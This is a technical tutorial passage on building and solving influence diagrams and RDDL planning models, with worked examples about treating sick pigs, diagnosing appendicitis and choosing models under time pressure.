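The constants block lists the objects and any constants that differ from their defaults. If the third pig came from a farm with an outbreak, the modeller could add `PRIOR(p3) = 0.3` without changing the template. Taitler and colleagues give the example of a model of a pole balancing on a cart, which a user can adapt to conditions on the Moon by changing the gravity constant.

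The instance block gives the starting state, the horizon, the discount factor and how many actions are allowed at once (here, any number). Several instances can share one constants block, for example to compare different starting states on the same farm.

The pig problem starts at month 0 because of two features of pyRDDLGym. It begins every run from the same fixed state, so an instance cannot give a pig a 0.1 probability of being ill at the start. It also produces observations only after a transition, so the farmer would have to make his first treatment decision without a test result. The extra month solves both problems because the first transition draws each pig's health from its prior probability and then produces the test result for month 1.

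The horizon must allow for this extra month. According to pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description*, a horizon of 10 covers times 0 to 9, so the pig farm needs a horizon of 4 to reach month 3. With a horizon of 3, the run would end before the sale. Injections would then cost money and earn nothing, so a solver would correctly recommend never treating.

### Grounding the template for three pigs

Grounding replaces the parameters with the objects of one instance. A variable with one parameter becomes one ordinary variable per object, and a variable with several parameters becomes one for every valid combination of objects. The program copies the rules in the same way, so the rule for `ill'(?p)` becomes separate rules for `ill'(p1)`, `ill'(p2)` and `ill'(p3)`, and each sum over pigs becomes a sum of three terms. pyRDDLGym's *Getting Started* notes that the grounded and original forms should give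 the same numerical results.

With three pigs, each step has ten variables: three health variables, three test results, three treatment decisions and the month. With n pigs, each step has 3n + 1 variables. Over times 0 to 3, the three-pig model has 37 variables instead of 40 because there are no test results at time 0.

Three hand-drawn copies of the pig diagram would need only 21 chance and decision nodes. The other 16 variables come from how the template handles time: four copies of the month, three placeholder health values at time 0, three test results in the month of sale, and six treatment decisions that the precondition blocks. A compiler can remove these, but a modeller should expect the program to have more variables than a drawing has nodes.

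*OPINE-World* uses RDDL to record the rules that an agent learns by exploring a game. *OPINE-World* (2026) gives a general formula for the transition probabilities of a grounded model. If s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state, then

P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ ∏ P(X′(o) | parents of X′(o))

The outer product runs over the state variables X in the template, and the inner one runs over the objects o that can fill in each variable's parameters. For example, suppose p1 is ill and treated, while p2 and p3 are healthy and untreated. The probability that all three are healthy next month is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32.

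The grounded model still has a separate probability table for each pig. A single table for the whole herd would need 64 rows, one for each pairing of the 8 combinations of health with the 8 combinations of treatment. Each row would have 8 probabilities, making 512 in total. Each pig's table needs four probabilities of illness, and these are the same for every pig.

### A shared limit on treatments

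So far, only the calendar links the three pigs, so the farmer can solve the problem for one pig and apply the answer to all three. If he treats only in month 2, and only the pigs that test positive that month, he expects 764.4 per pig, or about 2,293 in total.

Suppose the vet has time for only one injection a month. The modeller can set `max-nondef-actions` to 1 in the instance, so that at most one action can differ from its default value, or add a precondition to the domain that requires the number of treatments to be at most 1. The precondition is safer if the farmer also makes other choices, such as whether to pay for a test, because `max-nondef-actions` counts those too.

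The limit adds no variables, and it reduces the possible joint treatments each month from eight to four: none, or any one of the three pigs. But the farmer can no longer decide on each pig separately. If two pigs test positive in month 2, he has to use their earlier tests to choose between them. If he treated neither in month 1, a pig that tested positive in both months is ill with probability 0.90, and one that tested positive only in month 2 is ill with probability 0.69, so he should treat the pig with two positive tests.

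Without the limit, the farmer can use the same table for each pig in month 2. It has 8 rows, one for each combination of first test, first treatment and second test. With the limit, he needs a single table for the whole herd. There are 8 possible sets of results in month 1, 4 possible treatments and 8 sets of results in month 2, so the table has 256 rows.

The limit also costs money. Suppose the farmer still treats only in month 2 and picks a positive pig at random. At least one pig tests positive with probability 0.64, and treating one raises the expected profit by 127 kroner. The herd's expected profit is then about 2,264 kroner, 29 less than without the limit. The farmer can recover part of the loss by using the first test to choose which pig to treat.

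Limiting the total number of injections over all the months would require another state variable, the number of doses left. Its value each month would depend on its value the month before and on all the treatment decisions.

Researchers sometimes change the limit to suit their software. *Vejde* (2025) describes a method that learns one policy for all instances of a domain. Its experiments used eight competition domains, each with ten instances that differed in starting values and numbers of objects. The researchers edited the instances to allow only one action per step but left the domain files unchanged. Some tools accept only certain limits. pyRDDLGym's add-on for reinforcement learning, which learns policies by trial and error, accepts a limit on yes-or-no actions only if it is one or too high to have any effect, so a limit of two injections for three pigs would raise an error.

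### Which variables may depend on which

Any rule may use a constant. The rule for a state variable's next value may use current states, actions and intermediate variables. It may also use the next values of other state variables, unless the user switches this option off. Observations depend on the state after the transition, so the test rule contains `ill'(?p)` with a prime. Preconditions and termination conditions use only current values.

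The rules must not form a loop. Suppose two pigs share a pen, and one rule says that p1 will be ill next month exactly when p2 is ill that same month, while another says that p2 will be ill exactly when p1 is. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives 1 for both pigs being ill and 1 for both being healthy, so the probabilities add up to 2. A simulator also could not start, because it would need each pig's health before it could draw the other's.

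pyRDDLGym finds such loops by building a graph of the rules and sorting it so that every variable comes after the ones it depends on. If no such order exists, the program reports an error. In Sanner's original language, the modeller had to number the levels of the intermediate variables by hand to show this order.

The usual repair is to delay the influence by one time step. If p1's health next month depends on p2's health this month, and p2's on p1's, infection can pass in both directions without creating a loop. Similarly, in the wildfire model, a cell with k burning neighbours catches fire in the next step with probability 1/(1 + e^(4.5 − k)), which is about 3% for one burning neighbour and 38% for four.

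The ban on loops can exclude reasonable models. For example, dirty water might carry an infection downhill through a row of pens within a single month. Each pig's health at the next step then depends on the health of the pig above it at that same step. The grounded graph has no loop, but the template's rule for `ill'` refers to `ill'`, which pyRDDLGym's language guide forbids. Sanner's slides propose allowing such rules in a second version of RDDL if the grounded graph has no loops.

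### Object classes

Twelve years before RDDL, *Structured Representation of Complex Stochastic Systems* (Friedman, Koller and Pfeffer, 1998) extended object-oriented Bayesian networks, another way to reuse parts of a model. A modeller defines a class, such as a server in a computer network, and creates as many objects from it as the system needs. Each object has inputs, outputs and internal variables, and the rest of the model can interact with it only through its inputs and outputs. In RDDL, by contrast, any rule may refer to any object's variables.

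Earlier versions of this approach assumed that every output of an object depended on all its inputs, so two objects that influenced each other always appeared to form a loop. Friedman and colleagues removed this restriction by listing, for each output, the inputs it depends on. A pig object would have treatment as an input and the test result as an output. This month's test does not depend on this month's treatment, so the test's list would be empty. A farmer object could then use the test to choose the treatment without creating a loop.

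Their classes can also use time steps of different lengths, whereas RDDL uses the same step for everything. A traffic model may need 30 steps a second to follow a car, but the weather changes much more slowly. If the weather has an hourly step, an hour of traffic needs one copy of the weather variables instead of 108,000.

The framework has chance variables but no decisions or utilities. To use it for the pig farm, a modeller would have to either fix the farmer's policy in advance and treat it as another probability table, or add decision and utility nodes to the language.

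### DynaMoL

Leong (1994), in *An Integrated Approach to Dynamic Decision Making under Uncertainty*, separated what the modeller writes from what the computer solves, arguing that the two tasks need different forms. A doctor thinks about complications, side effects and rules for stopping a drug, while a solver takes a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. She attributed most of the weaknesses of existing methods to using one form for both.

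Her language, DynaMoL, lets the modeller describe a problem in two views. The transition view shows which states can follow each other under a given action. The influence view shows the events that make those changes more or less likely. A translator turns the description into a semi-Markov decision process, which resembles an MDP but allows the time between transitions to vary. If the modeller has described a transition through its events, the translator has to combine their probabilities:

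P(next state | state, action) = Σ P(event | state, action) × P(next state | event, state, action)

The sum runs over all the possible combinations of events.

Leong tested the language on the real case of a 52-year-old man at a Boston hospital who had an intermittent irregular heartbeat. The drug quinidine made the episodes less frequent but increased his risk of sudden death. He also took warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. The doctors wanted to know whether quinidine was worth its risk, and what the best treatment would be over the next five years. Leong answered both questions with one model and two slightly different sets of numbers, much as two RDDL instances can share a domain.

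The case also had rules that are easy to state but awkward to express as a list of states. For example, if the patient had a serious bleed, he had to stop taking warfarin permanently. To satisfy the Markov condition, the solver's version needs separate states for patients who may and may not take warfarin. DynaMoL includes constraints for writing such rules directly. However, Leong's prototype covered only part of the language and offered one solution method.

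### Generating instances automatically

A program can generate the instances. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that does this. One domain file covers the whole household and contains the variables for objects and appliances, the effects of actions, the constraints and the rewards. For each task, such as making toast, the system generates an instance file with the relevant objects and goal.

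A language model predicts which tasks the person will want next. The system matches the current task and the next one to goals in RDDL, and a planning program chooses the actions. The person may drop things or fail to finish a step, so the domain contains probabilities for human actions. The robot can pick up a fragile glass itself or put a mop nearby in case the person drops the glass.

Dash and colleagues tested the system in a simulated home on five pairs of tasks, such as serving toast and coffee, and it completed about 84% of them. The same planner completed 57% without the model of human behaviour and the rewards for preparing for accidents. The language model alone completed 20%, but it was Llama 3.3, which is well behind current models, so this result is weak evidence of what they can do without a planner.

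Most of the improvement over the plain planner came from recovering from accidents. In 150 trials, human failures fell only from 61 to 53, but the robot recovered from 41 of the 53, compared with 2 of the 61. The comparison shows that a program can generate usable instances from a shared domain, at least in simulation and for a small set of known tasks. It does not measure the benefit of templates, because both versions used RDDL.

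### Large models and repeated errors

A template stays the same length however many objects an instance has, but the grounded model grows with the number of objects. In the wildfire domain, each cell has two yes-or-no state variables, one for whether it is burning and one for whether it has run out of fuel. A 3 × 3 map therefore has 18 state variables, and a 10 × 10 map has 200, which allow 2²⁰⁰ states, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The number of constant values also grows. The constant that records which cells are neighbours has four parameters, two for each cell's position, so it has 100 million possible entries on a 100 × 100 map.

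Reusing a template reduces the writing but not necessarily the computation. Friedman and colleagues translate their object models into ordinary Bayesian networks to calculate with them. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of time steps if the calculation follows the boundaries between objects, or with the number of variables that link one step to the next if it separates the past from the future.

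An error in a template, whether in a rule or a probability, affects every instance. In the shortened wildfire rules on Sanner's slides, cutting away fuel lowers the reward and has no other effect, so a solver using them would never recommend it on any map. The version in *Fighting Wildfires* includes the missing effect. Dash and colleagues first estimated the probabilities of human behaviour from ten simulated trials per task and refined them later. These probabilities are in the domain file, so any remaining errors carry over to every instance generated from it.

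RDDL offers a partial check through state invariants, conditions that must hold at the start and after every step. For example, an invariant can require each lift to be on exactly one floor. Invariants catch impossible states but not wrong probabilities. To catch wrong probabilities, the modeller can run an instance with one pig and compare the results with the values worked out by hand in the previous section. If the template also has a rule for infection between pigs, the modeller needs a test with at least two, because the rule has no effect on a single pig.

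## Choosing the variables and the detail a case needs

The pig-farm template lists its variables in advance, and every instance uses all of them. This works as long as the cases are similar. A single template covering every pig disease would need hundreds of variables, most of them irrelevant to any one animal, and an RDDL instance cannot leave variables out. In knowledge-based model construction, the modeller instead writes a knowledge base of general rules about what affects what. A program then selects the rules that matter for one decision and assembles them into a small influence diagram.

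### Working backwards from what matters

Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992), in *From knowledge bases to decision models*, use the example of an aircraft engine that has begun to smoke. The airline can replace the engine, which is expensive but will probably keep the flight on schedule, or try a cheaper repair that may fail and delay it. ALTERID, a program by Breese, would build the diagram as follows:

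1. It starts with the utility, which depends on the cost of the work and on whether the aircraft is available for its flight.
2. It chains backwards, looking up what influences these quantities. Availability depends on the type of fault and on the choice between repair and replacement. The knowledge base marks that choice as the airline's own, so it becomes a decision node.
3. It ends each chain at a variable with a known value or a prior probability. The type of fault has a prior, so the program doesn't look for its causes.
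4. It chains forwards from the variables it has found, looking for relevant facts. A fault can cause smoke, so the smoke report enters the diagram.
5. It adds the information arcs, here one from the smoke report to the decision.

The knowledge base also supplies the probabilities. On a DC-10, the chance of heavy smoke is 0.75 with a bearing fault and 0.01 without one. If one engine in fifty had such a fault, a report of heavy smoke would raise the probability of a fault from 0.02 to about 0.6. For another type of aircraft, the program would use a different rule.

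Rules written one at a time may not specify how causes combine. A doctor may know how often jaundice causes yellow skin and how often a liver disease does, but not how often the two cause it together. A common solution is the "noisy-OR" assumption that each cause works independently. If one produces the symptom with probability p and the other with probability q, together they produce it with probability p + (1 − p)q. For example, if p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the combined probability is 0.9.

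Wellman and colleagues consider keeping variables out perhaps the hardest part of the task. In medicine, some chain of associations connects almost any two events, so a program that follows every chain may retrieve most of the knowledge base. Another program, SUDO-PLANNER, therefore starts with a coarse model and adds detail gradually. For a patient with a bulge in the main abdominal artery, it begins with a single link recording that a larger bulge is worse. It then adds the risk of rupture, followed by the option of surgery. It may then be able to conclude that surgery is the right choice above some size, without modelling each complication. It cannot calculate that size, because its links record only whether an influence is positive or negative.

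A program can also start from a large diagram and simplify it. *Decision-model construction with multilevel influence diagrams* (Wu and Poh, 2000) begins with a diagram that contains every known detail of a subject and defines operations for moving between it and simpler versions. For example, a user can remove a node's parents or merge several similar nodes into one.

### One patient with abdominal pain

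In a dynamic problem, the relevant variables can change while the decision maker waits. Appendicitis often begins with pain in the middle of the abdomen that later moves to the lower right. Waiting makes the diagnosis clearer, but the appendix may rupture, which raises the risk of death from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 42. Operating early may mean removing a healthy appendix.

*Dynamic Network Construction and Updating Techniques* (Provan and Clarke, 1992) describes DYNASTY, a program that builds an influence diagram for a patient with abdominal pain and updates it as findings arrive. Its complete network has 78 nodes and 530 arcs. The paper's example is a real patient, a 25-year-old woman who had been in pain for 14 hours, with nausea and vomiting but no fever. DYNASTY traced her findings back to their possible causes and produced a diagram with 15 nodes and 21 arcs. The decision node had six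 options, including waiting, further tests and surgery.

The probability of each finding depends on how long the patient has been ill, so DYNASTY used its tables for 12 to 15 hours after the start of symptoms. The starting time was uncertain, so it also tried the tables for the intervals just before and just after. The best action stayed the same, so it kept its original diagram. DYNASTY treats two diagrams as equivalent if they lead to the same action, even if they suggest different diagnoses.

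The diagram gave appendicitis a probability of 0.91, including 0.04 for an appendix that had already ruptured. Waiting four more hours would raise the probability of rupture to 0.06. Among 100 such patients, immediate surgery would therefore remove about nine healthy appendixes, while waiting would allow two more ruptures. Under the model, waiting was the better choice, because immediate surgery would have been better only if the probability of appendicitis exceeded 0.97.

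Four hours later, the symptoms had barely changed. The diagram needed only new probabilities, and the threshold for surgery fell to 0.95 because a rupture had become more likely. The surgeon operated and found a normal appendix. That result is consistent with the model's initial recommendation to wait, but one patient is not enough to judge whether the probability of 0.91 was accurate.

Provan and Clarke also consider two hypothetical changes in the woman's condition. In the first, she loses her appetite and her abdominal muscles tense when touched. DYNASTY can add these findings as new nodes without rebuilding the rest of the diagram. The probability of appendicitis rises to 0.98, and surgery becomes the better choice. In the second, the doctor finds a lump and the pain has spread, which suggests a rupture. Splitting the appendicitis node into "intact" and "ruptured" would miss some causal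 arrows, so DYNASTY builds a new diagram from the knowledge base. That diagram gives a ruptured appendix a probability of 0.87 and supports an immediate operation.

### Which variables change over time

A temporal influence diagram, another name for a dynamic one, soon takes a lot of computation to solve if every variable has an arc into the next period. In *Tradeoffs in Constructing and Evaluating Temporal Influence Diagrams*, a paper from 1993, Provan (2013) suggests letting only some variables evolve. When modelling an illness, the modeller can choose the variables that drive it, such as inflammation, and let symptoms like vomiting follow from them. But doctors can rarely measure inflammation directly, so the modeller may prefer to track the symptoms, for which there are more data.

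Provan compared four versions of the abdominal-pain network over five periods, using scores that add a model's prediction error to a penalty for each parameter. The best model depended on how heavily the score penalised size. With no penalty, a second-order model narrowly scored best. With a moderate penalty, a first-order model scored best, and on two other criteria the version that tracks symptoms did. This was only a pilot study, and it assumed that the first-order model was the true one.

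### Different timetables for different variables

The time-critical dynamic influence diagram, which dates from 1999, lets the modeller choose the times at which each variable has a value. Xiang and Poh (2013), in *Time-Critical Dynamic Decision Making*, define a condensed form for modelling and an expanded, or "deployed", form for solving. The condensed form shows each variable once, with a list of its times. Solid arrows stand for influences within a time step, and broken arrows for influences that take effect later.

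Formally, a condensed diagram has seven parts: a master list of times, the decision variables, the chance variables, the utility functions, the immediate arcs, the delayed arcs and the probability tables. Each variable's timetable is a subset of the master list. If a delayed arc runs from X to Y, then Y at time i depends on X at time

j = max{k in X's timetable : k < i}

When a variable X changes less often than a variable it affects, the affected variable at time i depends on X at the most recent time before i at which X has a value. Suppose a pig's health changes every month, but the farm's hygiene changes only in months 1, 4, 7 and 10, and each change first affects health a month later. Health in month 4 then depends on hygiene in month 1, and health in month 5 depends on hygiene in month 4. A one-year model needs 12 variables for health but only four for hygiene.

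A program produces the expanded form by unrolling the diagram over the master list of times. It then sets each variable's missing values to its most recent scheduled value, so hygiene in months 2 and 3 equals hygiene in month 1. Finally, it deletes nodes that no longer affect anything and fills in the probability tables.

Xiang and Poh's main example is a cardiac arrest. The doctor watches the patient's heart rhythm and chooses treatments at one-minute intervals. If effective circulation stops for more than five minutes, the patient may suffer brain damage. The modeller can simplify the diagram by removing variables, for example leaving out brain damage after a massive heart attack. The modeller can also simplify it by lengthening the time steps, for example keeping minutes 1 and 3 but not minute 2.

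### When computing takes too long

A detailed model may recommend a better treatment but take so long to solve that the patient gets worse. Xiang and Poh compare models by subtracting the cost of this delay:

net value of model m = u*(m) − C(m)

Here u*(m) is the highest expected utility in model m, and C(m) is the cost of the time needed to solve it, which depends on the size of each time slice and the number of slices. The difficulty is that finding u*(m) for every model means solving them all, which takes even longer. Xiang and Poh therefore propose storing a set of models in advance and deciding how much computing time to allow. If Q(t) is the highest expected utility among the models that a computer can solve within time t, then extending the time from t₀ to t has the value

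EVC(t) = [Q(t) − Q(t₀)] − [cost of t − cost of t₀]

EVC stands for expected value of computation. Suppose a hospital has three models and each second of delay reduces utility by 0.002 units.

| Model | Solving time | Expected utility | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 5 seconds | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 20 seconds | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Fine | 60 seconds | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.78 |

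Extending the time from 5 to 20 seconds gains 0.08 and loses 0.03, so it is worthwhile. Extending it from 5 to 60 seconds gains 0.10 but loses 0.11, so it is not. The pig farmer doesn't face this trade-off, because a computer can solve even his monthly model almost instantly.

The method has a weakness when the models contain different variables. A model that leaves out a possible harm, such as brain damage, may give a higher expected utility than a more accurate model. It would be safer to calculate the expected utility of each simple model's strategy in the most detailed model. The hospital could do this in advance, when it stores the models.

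Xiang and Poh give no numerical results. When they wrote the paper, they were still applying the method to the care of head injuries at a hospital in Singapore.

### Deriving utility nodes from a causal graph

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proposes an algorithm for a different part of the work, deciding which utility nodes a diagram needs and which variables should have arrows into them. The algorithm starts from a causal graph and a list of the variables that contribute value of their own. For each variable on the list, it creates one utility node and draws arrows into that node from the variable and its children in the causal graph.

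The children are there because of how Vassend divides up the total utility. The value of x given y is what x adds once y is present:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

The total utility is then the sum of what each variable adds given its children:

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ u(Xᵢ | children of Xᵢ)

In Vassend's example, an antibiotic affects a patient's symptoms and may cause an adverse reaction. Both affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare, and the length of stay also affects welfare. If all four outcomes have value of their own, the algorithm creates four utility nodes. The utility node for symptom relief has arrows from symptom relief, length of stay and welfare, while the utility node for welfare has only one arrow, from welfare.

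On the pig farm, the variables with their own value are the two treatments and the pig's final health. The algorithm would create the same three utility nodes as the hand-drawn diagram, but add arrows from Health 2 to the first cost node and from Health 3 to the second. These arrows are harmless, and the modeller can delete them, because an injection costs 100 kroner whatever the pig's health.

The method makes two main assumptions. The first is that the graph includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. The second is that once a variable's children are fixed, only its ancestors can change the value it adds. For example, some patients have a risk factor that makes an adverse reaction more likely. Once we know whether the reaction occurred and whether the symptoms improved, the risk factor should not change the value of having given the antibiotic. If the modeller leaves the reaction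 out of the graph, the risk factor still changes that value, but the graph has no path to show why. The modeller can fix this by adding the reaction, assigning its value and revising the values of its direct causes. The other terms stay the same.

The modeller still has to specify the causal graph, the valued variables, the probabilities, the utilities and what is known at each decision. The method also assumes a single known graph without loops. Vassend supports it with proofs and worked examples, so the case for it is theoretical so far.

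### When the program omits something important

The main objection to automatic construction is that a program may leave out the variable that matters most. *Dynamic Network Updating Techniques For Diagnostic Reasoning* (Provan, 2013), an earlier paper on DYNASTY from 1991, gives an example. For a patient with nausea and general abdominal pain, a program might build a diagram with only an upset stomach and food poisoning as possible causes. These symptoms can also be early signs of appendicitis. The diagram omits appendicitis and the option to operate, so its best strategy may be dangerous, and nothing in the solution would reveal the omission.

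A program could try to calculate how much the missing parts might change its answer. In *Integrating Model Construction and Evaluation*, written in 1992, Goldman and Breese (2013) describe a program that can stop at any point and give a provisional probability. They found that guaranteed limits on this probability are usually uninformative, because the next rule might add strong evidence for or against the diagnosis. The alternatives are to treat the unfinished diagram as complete or to let each missing probability lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but later additions can overturn the result of either method.

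One reply to the objection is to estimate whether a possible addition is worth making. Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, a paper from 1993, define the expected value of a refinement as

EVR = E[max μₖ] − max E[μₖ]

where μₖ is the expected utility of action k after the refinement. The first term is the average result if the decision maker refines the model and then chooses. The second is the result of choosing now. The same formula applies to adding a variable, describing one in more detail or estimating a probability more carefully.

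Suppose the pig farmer can treat only in month 2, using that month's test, and wonders whether to include each pig's farm of origin in the model. One pig in ten comes from a farm with an outbreak and has an initial risk of illness of 0.55. The others have a risk of 0.05, so the average is still 0.1. Pigs from the outbreak farm are worth treating even after a negative test, and doing so earns an average of 10 kroner more per pig from that farm. This comes to about 1 krone per pig across all pigs, so the farmer should include the variable only if finding out a pig's origin costs less than that. If the outbreak raised the risk only to 0.3, the best rule would be the same for every pig and the variable would be worth nothing.

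This test helps a modeller choose between refinements they have already thought of. They must estimate how each refinement might change the expected utilities, which they cannot do for a disease nobody has considered. Poh and Horvitz had not yet tried the method in real decision analyses.

The other reply is to have an expert review the diagram. A surgeon who saw the two-cause diagram would probably notice that appendicitis was missing, and a diagram with 15 nodes is much easier to check than one with 78. Review works best when the expert did not write the knowledge base. Clarke, the surgeon on the DYNASTY project, defined its causal model and estimated its utilities and many of its probabilities, so when reviewing a diagram he could easily have missed the same things he overlooked when building the model.

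There is little evidence on how often these programs leave out something important. Wellman and colleagues wrote in 1992 that "none of the existing systems are ready for routine use" and that people's ability to write large knowledge bases was mostly untested. Wu and Poh report that RACHEL was effective at helping infertile couples choose a treatment, but it could handle only a single decision. The evidence is even weaker for sequential decisions. Provan and Clarke illustrate DYNASTY with one real patient and do not compare its small diagrams with the complete network over a series of cases.

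## Solving the diagram by working backwards

An exact solver works out the last decision first. The farmer's best choice in month 1 depends on what he will do in month 2, so the solver finds the best month 2 choice for every possible past and then uses those results to compare the options in month 1. The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the diagram, so before it starts, the solver removes the parts of the diagram that cannot affect the answer.

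### Removing nodes and arcs

A chance or decision node is barren if no arrow leaves it. Nothing depends on a barren node, so the solver can delete it. For example, the pig-farm template produces a test result in the month of sale, which is barren because the farmer has no treatment left to choose. Deleting one node may make another barren. If a model included the pig's appetite and a farmhand's note about it, and no decision used the note, the solver could delete the note and then the appetite.

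Some information arcs are also unnecessary, because the decision maker knows a fact that cannot change the choice. To find these arcs, the solver checks whether information can flow along any path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Two rules decide whether a node B blocks a path:

- If the arrows pass through B (A → B → C) or spread out from it (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks the path.
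- If the arrows meet at B (A → B ← C), B blocks the path unless we know B or something downstream of it.

Two nodes are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and they are then independent given what we know. Yuan, Wu and Hansen (2012), in *Solving Multistage Influence Diagrams using Branch-and-Bound Search*, state the test for an information arc from I to a decision D. The solver can delete the arc if

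I ⊥ (utility nodes downstream of D) | D and the other information at D

where ⊥ means "is d-separated from" and the bar means "given".

The farmer needs the result of the first test when he makes the second treatment decision. He knows none of the three health variables, so the path Test 1 ← Health 1 → Health 2 → Health 3 → Price is open and the arc from Test 1 to Treat 2 stays. If he could see Health 2 directly, it would block the path. The solver could then delete the arcs into Treat 2 from Test 1, Treat 1 and Test 2, which would leave Test 2 barren.

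The test uses only the arrows, so it may keep an arc that the actual numbers make irrelevant, but it never deletes one that could raise the expected utility. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) describe both kinds of removal as standard preparation, but warn that deleting arcs may be unsafe if the goal is not expected utility. For example, a farmer might want the best average result in the worst 5% of cases, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. Money he has already spent lowers the expected utility of every option equally, so it cannot change which is best on average. But it can determine whether a low sale price puts his total among the worst 5%.

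### Sums and maxima

Under perfect recall, the variables have a natural order. First comes what the decision maker sees before the first decision, then that decision, then what they see next, and so on. The variables they never see come last. For the pig farm, the order is Test 1, Treat 1, Test 2, Treat 2, and then the three health variables. The maximum expected utility (MEU) follows this order:

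MEU = Σ_Test 1 max_Treat 1 Σ_Test 2 max_Treat 2 Σ_Health 1, 2, 3 [ ∏ P ] × [ Σ u ]

As in the earlier formula for expected utility, the first bracket multiplies the probability table entries and the second adds the utilities. The solver works from right to left. It sums over the variables that stay hidden, picks the best option for the last decision, and averages over what the decision maker learned just before that decision, then repeats these steps for the previous decision.

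The solver cannot swap a sum with a maximum. Suppose the oil wildcatter has no seismic test:

Σ_oil P(oil) × max_drill profit = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 55

max_drill Σ_oil P(oil) × profit = max(0, 0.5 × (−70) + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200) = 20

In the first line, he chooses separately for each state of the ground, as if he could see the oil. In the second, he makes one choice without seeing it, as he must in reality. The solver can swap two neighbouring sums, however, so it may remove the three health variables in any order. Some orders produce much smaller tables than others.

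### Eliminating one variable at a time

Variable elimination does this calculation without listing every joint assignment. The version that Hansen describes keeps one collection of probability tables and another of utility tables. To remove a chance variable, the solver takes four steps:

1. It multiplies together the probability tables that mention the variable.
2. It sums the product over the variable's values and puts the result back in the collection.
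3. It divides the product by this sum to get the variable's probabilities given the other variables in those tables.
4. It adds up the utility tables that mention the variable and averages them using these probabilities.

To remove a decision, the solver adds up the utility tables that include it and keeps the highest total for each combination of the other variables' values. It records the options that gave those totals as the policy.

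In the pig diagram, removing Health 3 replaces the sale price with an expected price that depends on the pig's health and treatment in month 2. The expected price is 860 for a healthy untreated pig, 930 for a healthy treated one, 370 for an ill untreated one and 650 for an ill treated one. Removing the other two health variables gives a table with 16 entries, one for each combination of two tests and two treatments. Choosing the better second treatment reduces the table to 8 entries, and averaging over the second test reduces it to 4. Choosing the better first treatment reduces it to 2, and averaging over the first test gives a single number, the maximum expected utility.

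Jensen and Nielsen describe a simpler but less efficient method. After solving the last decision, the solver turns it into a chance node whose probability table is the policy it has just found. The second-to-last decision is now the last one, and the solver treats it the same way.

### The pig farm by hand

Let b be the probability that the pig is ill when the farmer makes his second decision. An untreated pig will be ill at the sale with probability 0.9b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.7b, and a treated one with probability 0.1 + 0.4b. Illness lowers the price by 700 kroner and an injection costs 100, so the two options are worth

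leave: 1000 − 700(0.2 + 0.7b) = 860 − 490b

treat: 1000 − 700(0.1 + 0.4b) − 100 = 830 − 280b

These are equal when b = 1/7, or about 0.14. If b is higher than that, the farmer should treat the pig.

The next step is to find b for every possible history. A positive first test raises the probability of illness from 0.1 to 0.08/0.17 = 0.47, and a negative one lowers it to 0.02/0.83 = 0.02. Call this new belief b₁. By the following month, the probability of illness is p = 0.2 + 0.7b₁ if the farmer left the pig alone, or p = 0.1 + 0.4b₁ if he treated it. Bayes' rule then takes account of the second test:

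after a positive test: b = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

after a negative test: b = 0.2p / (0.2p + 0.9(1 − p))

The table gives the results for all eight histories. The fourth column is the probability of the second test result, given the first two columns.

| First test | Month 1 choice | Second test | Probability | Belief b | Value if left | Value if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Leave | Positive | 0.471 | 0.90 | 419.0 | 578.0 |
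| Positive | Leave | Negative | 0.529 | 0.20 | 762.0 | 774.0 |
| Negative | Leave | Positive | 0.252 | 0.69 | 522.4 | 637.1 |
| Negative | Leave | Negative | 0.748 | 0.06 | 831.6 | 813.8 |
| Positive | Treat | Positive | 0.302 | 0.76 | 485.6 | 616.0 |
| Positive | Treat | Negative | 0.698 | 0.08 | 819.5 | 806.9 |
| Negative | Treat | Positive | 0.177 | 0.50 | 616.8 | 691.0 |
| Negative | Treat | Negative | 0.823 | 0.03 | 846.9 | 822.5 |

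The farmer can now compare his options in month 1. If the first test is positive, leaving the pig alone is worth 0.471 × 578 + 0.529 × 774, or about 682. Treating it is worth 0.302 × 616.0 + 0.698 × 819.5 − 100, or about 658. The injection raises the expected value of what follows by 76 kroner but costs 100. If the first test is negative, leaving the pig alone is worth about 783 and treating it about 719.

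The optimal strategy is therefore never to treat in month 1, and to treat in month 2 if either test was positive. Its expected utility is the average over the four histories that can occur:

0.08 × 578 + 0.09 × 774 + 0.209 × 637.1 + 0.621 × 831.6 = 765.47

The first test still matters, although it never leads to an injection in month 1. If the second test is negative, the probability of illness is 0.20 if the first was positive and 0.06 if it was negative. The treatment threshold of 1/7 lies between them, so the first result changes the decision for the 9% of pigs that test positive and then negative. Treating these pigs gains 12 kroner each, so a farmer who forgot the first result would lose only about 1 krone per pig on average across all pigs.

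### Removing nodes from the diagram

Shachter's 1986 algorithm does the same calculation by changing the diagram until only one number is left. As *A POMDP approach to influence diagram evaluation* describes it, the algorithm can delete barren nodes and perform three other operations:

- **Remove a chance node** whose only child is a utility node. The utility node takes over the chance node's parents, and its table now holds expected values.
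- **Remove a decision node** whose only child is a utility node, provided the decision maker knows all the utility node's other parents. The table now holds the best values, and the solver records the policy.
- **Reverse an arrow** between two chance nodes.

The solver uses Bayes' rule to reverse an arrow from X to Y:

P(y) = Σ_x P(y | x) P(x)

P(x | y) = P(y | x) P(x) / P(y)

Each node also gains the other's parents. Reversing the arrow from Health 1 to Test 1 gives Test 1 a 0.17 probability of being positive and gives Health 1 a new table, in which the probability of illness is 0.47 after a positive test and 0.02 after a negative one. The solver cannot reverse an arrow from X to Y if another directed path leads from X to Y, because the reversal would create a loop.

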